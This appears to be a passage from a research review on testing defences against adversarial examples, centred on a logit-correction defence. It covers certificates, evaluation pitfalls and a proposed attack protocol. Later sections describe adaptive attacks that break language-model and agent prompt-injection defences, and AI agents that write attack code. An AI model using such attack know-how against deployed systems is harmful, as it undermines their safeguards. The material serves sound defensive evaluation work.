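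Suppose the classifier answers only when the features are within a distance τ of a training example, and otherwise says "don't know". To cause an error, the attacker has to hit the ball of radius τ around an example of another class. In three dimensions, if τ is a tenth of the distance to that example, about 1 in 200 random lines through the starting point hits the ball. Each further dimension makes a hit roughly ten times rarer. With hundreds of dimensions and well-separated classes, the attacker almost never succeeds this way, even with many training examples to aim at.

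This does not contradict Tramèr's theorem, which applies only to attackers with a distance limit. Here the attacker has no limit to halve, and the defender does not know which direction to search.

The negative result concerns defences that must always answer, such as Li and colleagues' corrector, but it guarantees a successful attack only if the logits can be moved arbitrarily far. A budget of 16/255 does not allow that. Unlike Balcan and colleagues' attacker, though, a real attacker has the advantage of choosing the direction of movement. Adding a "don't know" option would do little against logit matching, because a defence with that option is still designed to answer near real examples. If the matched logits are within τ of an example from another class, the defence will give the wrong class.

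## Can it be proved that a corrected classifier cannot be evaded?

It can be proved for a single image, at least in principle. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the label a classifier gives an image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate. It can never exceed robust accuracy, because a certified image withstands every permitted attack, including those not yet invented. Attacks provide an upper bound on robust accuracy. If 420 of 1,000 test images are correctly classified and certified, and an attack makes the classifier wrong on 300, its robust accuracy on that test is between 42 and 70 per cent, and the other 280 images remain undecided.

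Li and colleagues' ResNet-50 corrector has a worst-case accuracy of at most 72.39 per cent at 16/255, because that is its accuracy when PGD attacks the base classifier. Nobody appears to have published a certificate for it, so the proven lower limit is still zero. A certificate would prove that no attack within 16/255 could evade the fixed corrector on the images it covered. If the defender retrained the corrector, the new weights would need a new proof.

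### Bounding every layer

One approach is to treat the corrector as two more layers of the network and calculate, layer by layer, how low or high each value can go across all the permitted images. The simplest version, interval bounds, records only a minimum and a maximum for each unit.

Suppose a toy corrector outputs ReLU(cat − fox) for cat, ReLU(dog − fox) for dog and a constant 0.1 for fox. The cat picture has logits (6, 5, 2), and an attack with a budget of 0.03 per pixel can move each logit by up to 0.3.

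| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Dog logit | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Fox logit | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Corrected cat score | 5.7 − 2.3 = 3.4 | 6.3 − 1.7 = 4.6 |
| Corrected dog score | 4.7 − 2.3 = 2.4 | 5.3 − 1.7 = 3.6 |

The lowest cat score is below the highest dog score, so the method issues no certificate. No permitted picture produces both scores, because one requires a fox logit of 2.3 and the other a fox logit of 1.7. The fox logit cancels in the difference between the two scores, so cat's lead over dog never falls below 5.7 − 5.3 = 0.4. Interval bounds certify this picture up to a budget of 0.025, half the true limit of 0.05.

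The error usually grows with every layer, and wide layers make it worse. Each hidden unit in Li and colleagues' corrector combines 1,000 logits. If every weight had size 0.03 and every logit could move by 0.1, the interval for a hidden unit would extend by 3 in each direction, because the calculation assumes that all 1,000 logits take their worst values at the same time.

Linear relaxations give tighter bounds by expressing each unit's limits as formulas in the pixels. In the toy example, the fox logit then cancels and the bound is exactly 0.4. The bounds become loose at any ReLU that is on for some permitted images and off for others. If the ReLU's input can lie anywhere from −1 to 3, the usual upper limit on its output is a straight line from 0 at an input of −1 to 3 at an input of 3. At an input of 0, that line allows an output of 0.75, although the real output is 0.

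Exact verification removes this slack by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. With k undecided ReLUs, there can be 2ᵏ cases. Good solvers rule out most of them early, but the method still works only for small networks. The corrector has 10,000 ReLUs, and ResNet-50 applies about 9.6 million more to each image.

Defenders can also train a network so that its bounds stay tight. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) applies one such method, CROWN-IBP, to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, gradually raising the perturbation size used in training from zero to 8/255. An image gets a certificate only if the lower bound on the true class's lead over every other class is positive. Li and colleagues' base classifiers were not trained this way, so the bounds on their logits would almost certainly be useless at 16/255 even before the corrector processed them.

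### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A function's Lipschitz constant is the furthest its output can move for each unit that its input moves. Under the ℓ2 norm, a change of length r to the image moves the logits by at most L_base · r, and the corrected scores by at most L_corrector · L_base · r. The gap between two scores can change by √2 times as much, because one can rise while the other falls. If the true class leads by m, its label is therefore safe for any change shorter than

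r = m / (√2 · L_base · L_corrector)

If the lead is 3 and the constants are 50 and 2, then r = 3 / (1.414 × 100) ≈ 0.021. Spread evenly over ResNet-50's 150,528 input values, this is a change of about a seventieth of one brightness level per value. Li and colleagues' attacks could change each value by 16 levels.

Some of this pessimism comes from how the bound is calculated. Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, so researchers usually multiply the layers' constants instead, which can give a figure that is far too high. For example, if one layer multiplies its first value by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, the two layers together change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 100. Even for a small network that reads handwritten digits, *A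 Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports a bound of 140.6 with ordinary training. A network trained to keep the bound low had a bound of 9.8 and slightly better accuracy.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid the problem in *LipNeXt* by building a network from steps that cannot stretch distances. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. It mixes neighbouring parts of the image by shifting values sideways, where most image networks use convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on one channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. Every layer then has a constant of 1, so the product of the layers' constants is also 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that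 networks of this type provide a certificate after running the image through once.

### Why a better corrector is not enough

A defender could build the corrector in the same way, but that would not help much on a fragile base classifier. Suppose the corrector gives the right label to an attacked cat picture and to an ordinary dog picture, with a lead of at least m on both, and that their logits are a distance d apart. By the steepness argument given earlier for near-matches, √2 · L_corrector then has to be at least 2m/d. Putting this into the formula for the picture with the smaller lead gives

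r ≤ d / (2 · L_base)

This limit does not depend on the corrector, so the defender cannot raise it by training the corrector differently. If d = 4 and L_base = 50, at least one of the two pictures has a certified radius of 0.04 or less. Only a base classifier whose logits move less, relative to the distance between classes, can raise the limit.

That argument applies only to Lipschitz certificates, but no certificate of any kind is valid for an image if an allowed change causes it to be misclassified. Sabour and colleagues changed photographs by at most 10/255 and matched them to unrelated guides so closely that CaffeNet nearly always gave them the guide's label. If a corrector keeps that label, it misclassifies the altered photographs, so the originals can have no valid certificate at 10/255. The collisions discussed earlier would rule out certificates in the same way.

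Adversarial training changes this because it makes features and logits much harder to match. A corrector on a robust base classifier would therefore start with an advantage, although most of its robustness would come from the base. The corrector could also reduce that robustness, as several of the test-time defences that Croce and colleagues re-examined did.

### Voting under noise

Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of what is inside the classifier, so it can treat the base and the corrector as one black box. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, has the corrected classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability p, where p is above one half, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

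r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The proof uses the fact that moving the image by a distance r lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) also relies on this fact. The label stays the same as long as p is above one half, and Φ⁻¹(½) is 0, so the label cannot change within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 ≈ 0.32.

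Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the defender must estimate it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses 100 noisy copies to pick the class and 10,000 more to find a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. If that limit is below one half, the classifier abstains. For the limit to reach 0.9, about 9,090 of the 10,000 copies must get the same label. Even if all of them do, the limit is 0.9993 and the radius is only 0.80.

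Each certificate has a probability of up to 1 in 1,000 of being false, so a test on 1,000 images could easily include a false certificate. The test would also take 10.1 million runs of the base classifier, about four times as many as Li and colleagues needed to record their training logits. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation nearly tenfold by replacing most of the sampling with a formula. The certificate applies to the vote and not to the original classifier, so a service that wanted the guarantee would have to run the vote on every image it received.

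Noise with σ = 0.25 typically changes each value by tens of brightness levels, and ordinary classifiers perform poorly on such noisy images. The same work compares three earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, where ℓ1 is the sum of all the changes. Certified accuracy was between 10.2 and 12.8 per cent for networks trained without noise, which is close to guessing, and between 55.7 and 69.8 per cent for networks trained on noisy images. Li and colleagues' base classifiers were not trained on noisy images either. A corrector could learn from the logits of noisy images, but it could recover only the information that the base classifier had preserved in them.

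Another option is to remove the noise from each noisy copy before classifying it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does this on ImageNet with a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to remove noise, followed by an existing classifier with 88.6 per cent accuracy. This would also work with a corrected classifier, but the diffusion model would then provide most of the robustness. It also needs the whole image, which Li and colleagues wanted to avoid using.

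### Mixing an accurate classifier with a robust one

A second classifier's scores can give a defence on the output side something reliable to use. Bai, Anderson and colleagues combine an ordinary classifier, which is accurate but fragile, with an adversarially trained one:

p_mix = (1 − α) · p_accurate + α · p_robust

where each p is a list of probabilities and α is at least one half. They prove that if the robust classifier keeps its chosen class ahead of every other by at least (1 − α)/α throughout the budget, the mixture keeps the same label. The most harm the accurate classifier can do is to put all its probability on one wrong class, which costs the right class 1 − α. The robust classifier's lead is worth at least α · (1 − α)/α, which is also 1 − α.

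For α = 0.8, the robust classifier must favour the correct class by a lead of 0.25. Suppose an attack on an image of a cat makes the accurate classifier certain of "dog". If the robust classifier gives cat 0.6 and dog 0.3, a lead of 0.3, the mixture gives cat 0.48 and dog 0.44, and the answer is still correct. If the robust classifier gives cat 0.5 and dog 0.35, a lead of only 0.15, the mixture gives cat 0.40 and dog 0.48, and the attack succeeds. Mixing logits instead of probabilities would not give this protection, because an attacked classifier can produce a logit large enough to outweigh any lead the robust classifier has.

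The proof requires no assumptions about the accurate classifier, so Li and colleagues' corrected classifier could replace it. The corrector could then change the answer only where the robust classifier had low confidence, and the guarantee would still hold even if an attack defeated the corrector completely.

The guarantee also works with smoothing. If the robust part is a smoothed classifier whose two highest probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the mixture's certified radius is

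r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(α p₁) − Φ⁻¹(α p₂ + 1 − α) ]

For σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.32 when α = 1 and about 0.15 when α = 0.8. Giving the accurate classifier a larger share improves accuracy on clean images but reduces the certified radius.

Mixing works in practice because adversarially trained classifiers tend to be confident when they are right. Bai, Anderson and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10, and its average lead was 0.77 on attacked images that it classified correctly and 0.43 on clean images that it got wrong. The accurate classifier can therefore override many of the adversarially trained classifier's mistakes on clean images without often overriding its correct answers under attack.

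They then trained a third network to choose α for each image, which makes the method more like a corrector. When they trained this network on PGD attacks that ignored the network's gradients, the mixture had 57.22 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under that attack. A version of AutoAttack designed to lower α as well reduced accuracy to 39.85 per cent. Training on stronger attacks raised this to 42.66 per cent. That was still about ten points below the robust classifier alone under ordinary AutoAttack, though the mixture was nearly seven points more accurate on clean images. A better pair of classifiers narrowed the gap under AutoAttack, with 68.06 per cent accuracy for the mixture and 70.69 for the robust classifier alone. Clean accuracy was 95.23 per cent for the mixture and 93.25 for the robust classifier. The proof covers a variable α only if the defender sets a lower limit on it.

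*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the third network with a fixed formula. The formula standardises the robust classifier's logits, shrinks the small ones towards zero and raises the rest to a power, which increases the classifier's margin when it is confident and reduces it when it is not. The accurate classifier contributes only its top class. On CIFAR-10 the best α was 0.999, so the accurate classifier can change the prediction only when the robust classifier's two highest probabilities, after the transformation, are within about 0.001 of each other.

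| Classifier | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked (ℓ∞, 8/255) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked (ℓ∞, 4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier alone | 93.27% | 71.07% | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 81.48% | 58.50% |

The attacks behind these figures were adaptive. Picking a top class has no useful gradient, so the attack used the accurate classifier's ordinary probabilities for its gradient and routed most of the robust classifier's signal around the transformation. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy under attack was 41.80 per cent with this bypass and 42.97 per cent without it. Square Attack fooled the mixture on 12 images that the gradient attacks had missed without the bypass, but on none that they had missed with it. This is good evidence against gradient masking, though the same researchers designed the defence and the attack.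 The proof doesn't turn these figures into certified accuracy, because the robust classifiers' worst-case leads have only been estimated, using attacks.

### The best current figures

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a network by Bartoldson and colleagues as first on CIFAR-10 in RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. They reported about 74 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack in 2024. On ImageNet, the robust classifier in MixedNUTS had the highest verified accuracy on RobustBench, 59.56 per cent, when Bai, Zhou and colleagues chose it for their 2024 paper. That figure is for a budget a quarter the size of Li and colleagues'.

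Certified accuracy under the ℓ∞ norm is much lower. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) raises the best results for ordinary ReLU networks by an average of 0.37 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its result is still below the roughly 40 per cent achieved by SortNet, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also treats Lipschitz methods as clearly the best at 8/255. SortNet's 40 per cent and Bartoldson and colleagues' 74 per cent come from different networks, so together they do not give lower and upper bounds on the robust accuracy of either.

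Hu and colleagues have the strongest ℓ2 results among Lipschitz networks, using models with up to two billion weights. Smoothing does better on ImageNet, where a 2022 method by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified 71 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5. That method also puts a diffusion model in front of an existing classifier. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) still finds diffusion methods ahead on ImageNet, although its own method runs 9 to 12 times faster. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) presents HyCAS, a smoothing method that certifies 32.7 per cent of images at a radius of 1.5. This is the highest figure in that paper's comparison, but the 2022 method reached about 38 per cent at the same radius.

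The last column below converts each budget into the change, in brightness levels, that an attacker could make to every value at once.

| Data | Budget | Evidence | Accuracy | Source | Levels per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | attack | about 74% | Bartoldson and colleagues | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | proof | about 40% | SortNet | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | proof | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues | 0.65 |
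| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.75 | proof by sampling | 44.3% | HyCAS | 3.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | attack | 59.6% | robust classifier in *MixedNUTS* | 4 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | proof | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues | 0.09 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | proof | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues | 0.66 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.5 | proof by sampling | 32.7% | HyCAS | 0.99 |

An ℓ2 budget of 36/255 limits the length of the whole change, so it can't be compared directly with a budget of 8/255 on each value. None of the ImageNet certificates in the table covers a change of even one brightness level in every value. To cover Li and colleagues' budget of 16 levels, an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of about 24.

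### What a certificate leaves out

Certificates cover only the kind of change they are stated for. Brightening every value of an ImageNet picture by one level is a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.52, which is larger than the radius of every ImageNet certificate in the table. A slight rotation or a small sticker usually has a much greater ℓ2 length. *Auto-ART* (2026) recommends testing classifiers under several norms, because a good score under one can hide failures under another.

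The proofs also assume exact arithmetic. In the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 10 are about a millionth apart, so rounding could erase a proved lead of a ten-millionth. Lipschitz networks raise a similar issue in training. Hu and colleagues use an approximate update that leaves their matrices slightly non-orthogonal, and they restore orthogonality after each pass through the data. A strict certificate has to use the Lipschitz constant of the stored weights and allow for rounding when the network runs.

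An image without a certificate may still be safe. In Hu and colleagues' ImageNet test at a radius of 1, the network classified 41.0 per cent of the clean images correctly and had certificates for 22.4 per cent. The 18.6 per cent that it classified correctly without a certificate may include images that no attack within that radius can change, but only a stronger proof or a successful attack could show which they are.

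A service can compute a certificate around a picture it receives without knowing the picture's true label or whether someone has altered it. If the certificate's radius is 0.3 and the original picture lies within that distance, the classifier would have given the original the same label. That label can still be wrong, because the classifier may misclassify the original too.

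## What counts as showing that a defence fails, or that it holds?

Certificates still cover only small changes, so most claims of robustness rest on attacks that failed. A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. If someone claims that no change within 16/255 can fool a corrected classifier, one misclassified image within that limit refutes the claim, and anyone can check it by measuring the change and running the classifier. If the claim is instead that the classifier gets at least 72.39 per cent of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images right under every permitted attack, refuting it takes nearly 14,000 misclassified images. Li and colleagues report 72.39 per cent only for one particular attack, so an end-to-end attack that reduced accuracy to 5 per cent would not contradict their result. A failed attack proves very little, because a different loss or more steps might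 have succeeded.

An attack also has to respect the defence's threat model. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues note that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. If the claim is that a defence withstands ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack under another norm may show that the defence has little practical use, but it doesn't refute the claim. A fair attack on Li and colleagues' corrector should stay within the 16/255 that they allowed PGD.

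### The burden of proof

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a new defence to a claimed theorem. A mathematician can reject a proof by finding a mistake in it, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, a critic who shows that an evaluation used too weak an attack removes the support for its conclusion, even without producing an adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that we should start by assuming a defence is not robust.

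Many published defences have failed when re-evaluated. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists three well-known re-evaluations, which broke ten out of ten detectors, seven out of nine defences from a single conference and thirteen out of thirteen later defences. The researchers chose which defences to test, so the failure rate among all published defences could be lower. But Tramèr and colleagues, who broke the thirteen, chose them for variety and reported the result for every one.

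Describing a paper's tests as adaptive also doesn't show that its defence holds. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences evaluated with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Many of those tests reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for the new one.

### Scoring each image by its worst attack

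A real attacker needs only one method to work on a given image, and can use a different method on the next. In this made-up example, three attacks try to fool a corrected classifier on five images:

| Image | End-to-end PGD | Logit matching | Square Attack | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
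| 4 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | right | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

The average accuracy over the three attacks is 67 per cent, and accuracy under the most damaging attack is 60 per cent. But the attacker can fool the classifier on four of the five images, so the classifier's robust accuracy is at most 20 per cent. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-image score, although they note that in practice it is often close to the result of the most damaging attack.

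Li and colleagues reported each attack separately, so their results give only a range for per-image accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under both attacks. The PGD-trained corrector got 24.6 per cent of the PGD images and 14.3 per cent of the MIM images wrong, both within 16/255. Per-image accuracy would be 75.4 per cent if the errors overlapped as much as possible, and 61.1 per cent if they never overlapped.

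### What a sample can show

Suppose an attack fails on all 1,000 images in a random sample. If its true success rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. We can say with 95 per cent confidence that the attack succeeds on at most 0.3 per cent of such images. If it failed on all of 50,000 images, the limit would fall to 0.006 per cent.

Both limits apply only to the attack and settings tested. For example, testing Li and colleagues' DeepFool-trained corrector on more DeepFool images would have made the estimate of its recovery rate more precise, but would not have shown that it fails completely on PGD images.

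Random testing can also miss failures that an attacker could find. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately.

A small sample is often enough to show that a defence fails. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested two ways of cleaning the images that an AI agent receives from web pages, both of which need little computation. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0 per cent (confidence interval 28.3 to 51.7) when the attacker didn't know the defence. An adaptive attack reduced it to 8.3 per cent (1.7 to 16.7). The intervals are wide, but they are far enough apart that chance is a very unlikely explanation for the drop.

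With added random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6 to 12.1 per cent. That attack averaged only two draws of the noise at each step, whereas *Auto-ART* recommends at least 50 for evaluating random image-cleaning defences, so a more thorough attack might have lowered accuracy further. Evaluators of a random defence should also rerun each successful image with fresh randomness, in case the first success was luck. A corrector with fixed weights doesn't need this check. Each altered image that it gets wrong is proof by itself, so the attacker can retry any number of times and even tune the attack on the test images.

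### Checking the attack

When an attack fails, either the defence is robust or the attack is too weak. Several published standards help to tell these apart. The most detailed is the checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which includes these tests:

| Expected result | Likely fault if it does not occur |
|---|---|
| Many small steps succeed more often than one large step | A mistake in the attack, or a bad step size |
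| Accuracy never rises as the budget grows | The search is getting stuck |
| With a very large budget, accuracy falls to the level of guessing | The attack misses adversarial examples that must exist |
| Doubling the number of steps makes no difference | The attack stopped too early |
| Attacks without gradients rarely succeed where gradient attacks fail | The defence is masking its gradients |
| Thousands of random changes succeed less often than the attack | The attack is missing easy adversarial examples |

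Li and colleagues published their paper four months after the checklist appeared. They followed some of it by reporting clean accuracy and trying attacks that each corrector had not been trained on. But they tested PGD at only one budget, used no gradient-free attacks and never attacked the whole defence.

Carlini and colleagues warn against using the list to decide whether a defence works. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not satisfy them all.

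AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, addresses badly chosen settings by using four attacks that need little or no tuning. It counts an image as robust only if all four fail. RobustBench uses AutoAttack to compare models under the same conditions. It would have no directly comparable results for a corrector tested at 16/255, because its ImageNet ranking uses 4/255. RobustBench scores are most informative for ordinary networks with useful gradients.

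In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) define six measurements that reveal faults in an attack's search while it runs, such as vanishing gradients, and match the faults to repairs. They tried these on more than 15 models in three fields of application, and found two previously undescribed kinds of fault in many popular attack programs. This is a good way to find out why an attack failed, but a clean result shows only that none of the six known symptoms appeared.

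Zimmermann and colleagues instead plant a weakness and check whether the attack finds it. For each test image, their procedure has five steps:

1. Draw random altered versions of the image, some well inside the budget and some at its edge.
2. Run all of them through the network up to its last hidden layer and record the values there.
3. Replace the final linear layer with a new one that separates the two groups perfectly, giving the original image and the inner versions one label and the edge versions another. If no such layer exists, skip the image.
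4. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the new two-class network. Every edge version is an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one.
5. Try about as many random changes as the attack had steps. If these succeed too, the test was too easy to say much about the attack.

They also scale the new layer so its scores cover the same range as the old ones, because unusually large or small scores can make a weak attack fail.

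Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the defences in those eleven evaluations, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. These stronger attacks passed the test, which suggests that it can distinguish weak attacks from strong ones. Passing does not prove that an attack is strong enough, because a natural adversarial example may be harder to find than a planted one.

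The test works unchanged on Li and colleagues' corrector because its last layer is linear. The evaluator would keep ResNet-50 and the 10,000 hidden units, and replace only the weights W₂ and offsets b₂. If end-to-end PGD found the planted example for only 60 per cent of the images, a failure on the real corrector would be very weak evidence of robustness.

If a service used the corrector as a detector, an attack might pass the test while ignoring the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted version of the test, in which the attack must find an image that the detector flags. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both versions.

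### Can anyone automate adaptive attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They broke the thirteen defences with existing tools, but no single strategy worked on all of them, and each attack began with a person studying how the defence worked.

Carlini and Tramèr helped to build AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that tests whether language models can break published defences against adversarial images. Scoring needs no human judgement, because a program can count how many altered images the defence gets wrong. Finding usable defences was harder. The team filtered 612,495 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code, but could not get most of that code to run after a few hours of work. They ended up with 51 implementations from 46 papers.

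Carlini and colleagues report in the final version, from July 2025, that Claude Opus 4 broke 30 per cent of these implementations by itself. The best single model in the March version broke 21 per cent. The criterion is lenient, since a defence whose accuracy fell from 80 to 45 per cent would count as unbroken because 45 is more than half of 80.

The agents often failed for reasons unrelated to the defences' robustness. In the March version, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a software library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that don't exist in that version of the library.

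The newest results concern language models. According to *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The agents mainly recombined parts of earlier methods and tuned their settings. *Claudini* argues that such automated research should be the minimum standard for testing a defence. However, its agents searched for better general-purpose algorithms, which is a somewhat different task from finding the weak point of an unfamiliar defence.

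Tramèr and colleagues were right that a fixed script cannot replace an adaptive attack, but agents can now read the code of many published defences and write an attack for each one. In the March version, the agents' fees were only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. A new defence paper therefore has little excuse for leaving out such a test, though the TensorFlow failures show why an agent's lack of success is weak evidence that a defence holds.

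### Evaluating defences of language models

Evaluations of language model defences have had the same problems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) says that most relied on fixed or weak attacks, and reports that adaptive attacks fully or substantially broke twelve well-known defences. The paper also recommends including human attackers, because skilled people often succeeded where the automated attacks had failed. This differs from image classifiers, where a simple algorithm such as PGD usually does better than any person.

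A defence that keeps attackers' success rate low can also make the system much less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a range of defences for AI agents, first with fixed attacks and then with attacks that adapt automatically. On one benchmark, adapting raised the success rate against one filter from 6.6 to 14.8 per cent. Of the five defences that had stopped most of the fixed attacks, four made the agents much less useful. With one of them, the agents completed only 1.7 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 46.7 and 36.7 per cent for the same two models without a defence. For the same reason, a corrector's results against attacks need to be reported with its accuracy on clean inputs.

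*APEX* (2026) reports that three adaptive attacks never succeeded against the defence it proposes. On one benchmark, adapting the attack raised its success rate from 41 to 86.25 per cent against an undefended agent, and from 12.5 to 29.5 per cent against a rival defence. These increases make the attacks' failure against the new defence more convincing, since the adapted attack was not weak in general. It could still have missed a flaw that only the new defence has.

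What a test shows also depends on how it limits the attacker's effort. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows the attacker at most ten rounds of queries and doesn't let them reuse what they learnt on one page or defence for another. These limits make the comparison between defences fair, but the results are little evidence of how a defence would hold up against a patient attacker.

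### A protocol for the logit corrector

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out what each result of its proposed tests would mean. A test of the logit corrector should do the same, and should fix the threshold τ in advance. For the questions about fixed and retrained correctors, a τ of one half would be reasonable, so that a defence fails if it gets at least half of the test images wrong.

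| Question | What would establish a yes | What would establish a no |
|---|---|---|
| Does some attack beat this fixed corrector? | Permitted images that make it wrong on at least a share τ of the test set | Certified accuracy above 1 − τ |
| Does some attack survive retraining? | A procedure, chosen in advance, that still causes an error of at least τ on new images after retraining | A proof that covers every attack and the corrector trained on it |
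| Does some limit bind every corrector? | M separate pairs of exact collisions among n images, which gives a limit of M/n | For a particular limit τ, one corrector with certified accuracy above 1 − τ |

Answering "no" to the retraining question requires a proof, because experiments can only show that the answer is "yes". There is no established way to produce that proof, since every retrained corrector would need its own certificate.

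To run the missing experiment, a team would first rebuild Li and colleagues' ResNet-50 corrector. Their paper gives the layer sizes, the mixture of clean and attacked logits, the batch size (256), the learning rate (0.00005) and the weight decay (0.0001), which is a mild penalty on large weights. The copy's accuracy should come close to the original 73.85 per cent on clean images and 72.39 per cent under PGD, or the team may be testing a different defence. The team should then freeze the weights and publish them so that others don't have to rebuild the corrector. Carlini and colleagues mention that one group spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as attacking them.

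The team would next attack the frozen corrector on 5,000 random validation images, which keeps the margin of error below 1.5 points. They would run end-to-end PGD with a margin loss, logit matching with several guides, and Square Attack, each at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16/255. They would start the gradient attacks from at least ten random points, double the number of steps until the success rate stops rising, and score each image by its worst result. They should save the altered images as ordinary image files, then recheck the budget and the label. They should separately count the images that ResNet-50 already misclassified, so that label leaking cannot inflate the result.

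An evaluation should run the same attacks on the undefended ResNet-50 at every budget. At 16/255, the accuracy of both systems may well fall to almost zero, which would show that the corrector fails but not whether it had made attacks any harder. If the corrected classifier kept half of its accuracy at 2/255 while the undefended one lost nearly all of it, correction would have some value against weaker attackers.

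Logit matching is the natural first attack for the retraining question, because it doesn't depend on the corrector. The team would match each training image to a random guide, train a new corrector on the results, and test it on validation images attacked in the same way. With 100 steps per image, this takes about ten times as many attack steps as the original PGD recipe. They should also train correctors on a tenth and a third of the data. If recovery is still rising steeply with more data, a poor result may reflect too little training rather than a lack of information in the logits.

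The team would then attack the new corrector end to end, add those images to the training data and retrain, repeating this for a number of rounds fixed in advance. The training data should keep every earlier attack so that the corrector can still undo it. In each round, the team should measure the new corrector's accuracy on the attack it has just trained on, which helps show whether retraining can counter a known attack. They should also measure its accuracy under a fresh attack, which helps show whether an attack can evade a fixed corrector.

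To count collisions, the team would take pairs of validation images from different classes, alter both to bring their logits closer, and use the linear adjustment described earlier to remove any remaining difference. A pair counts only if all 1,000 stored logits are identical. The team must run both images through the network under the same conditions, because a graphics processor can add numbers in a different order when the batch changes, which alters the last digits. The team would then find the largest set of pairs that share no image, and report M/n separately for decimal pixels and for ordinary image files.

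If the retrained corrector recovers most of the matched images, the small differences left in their logits still reveal the class, and the attacker needs closer matches or a way to randomise those differences. If it recovers few of them, and a larger corrector trained on more data does no better, logit matching still works against correctors retrained with this recipe. Extending that result to every corrector would require exact collisions or a proven limit on the information in the logits.

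If the frozen corrector withstands every attack at 16/255, the team should run the planted-weakness test on their own attacks before drawing any conclusion. If the attacks pass, the corrector's robustness would be remarkable for so small a network, and the team should invite other researchers to attack the published weights.
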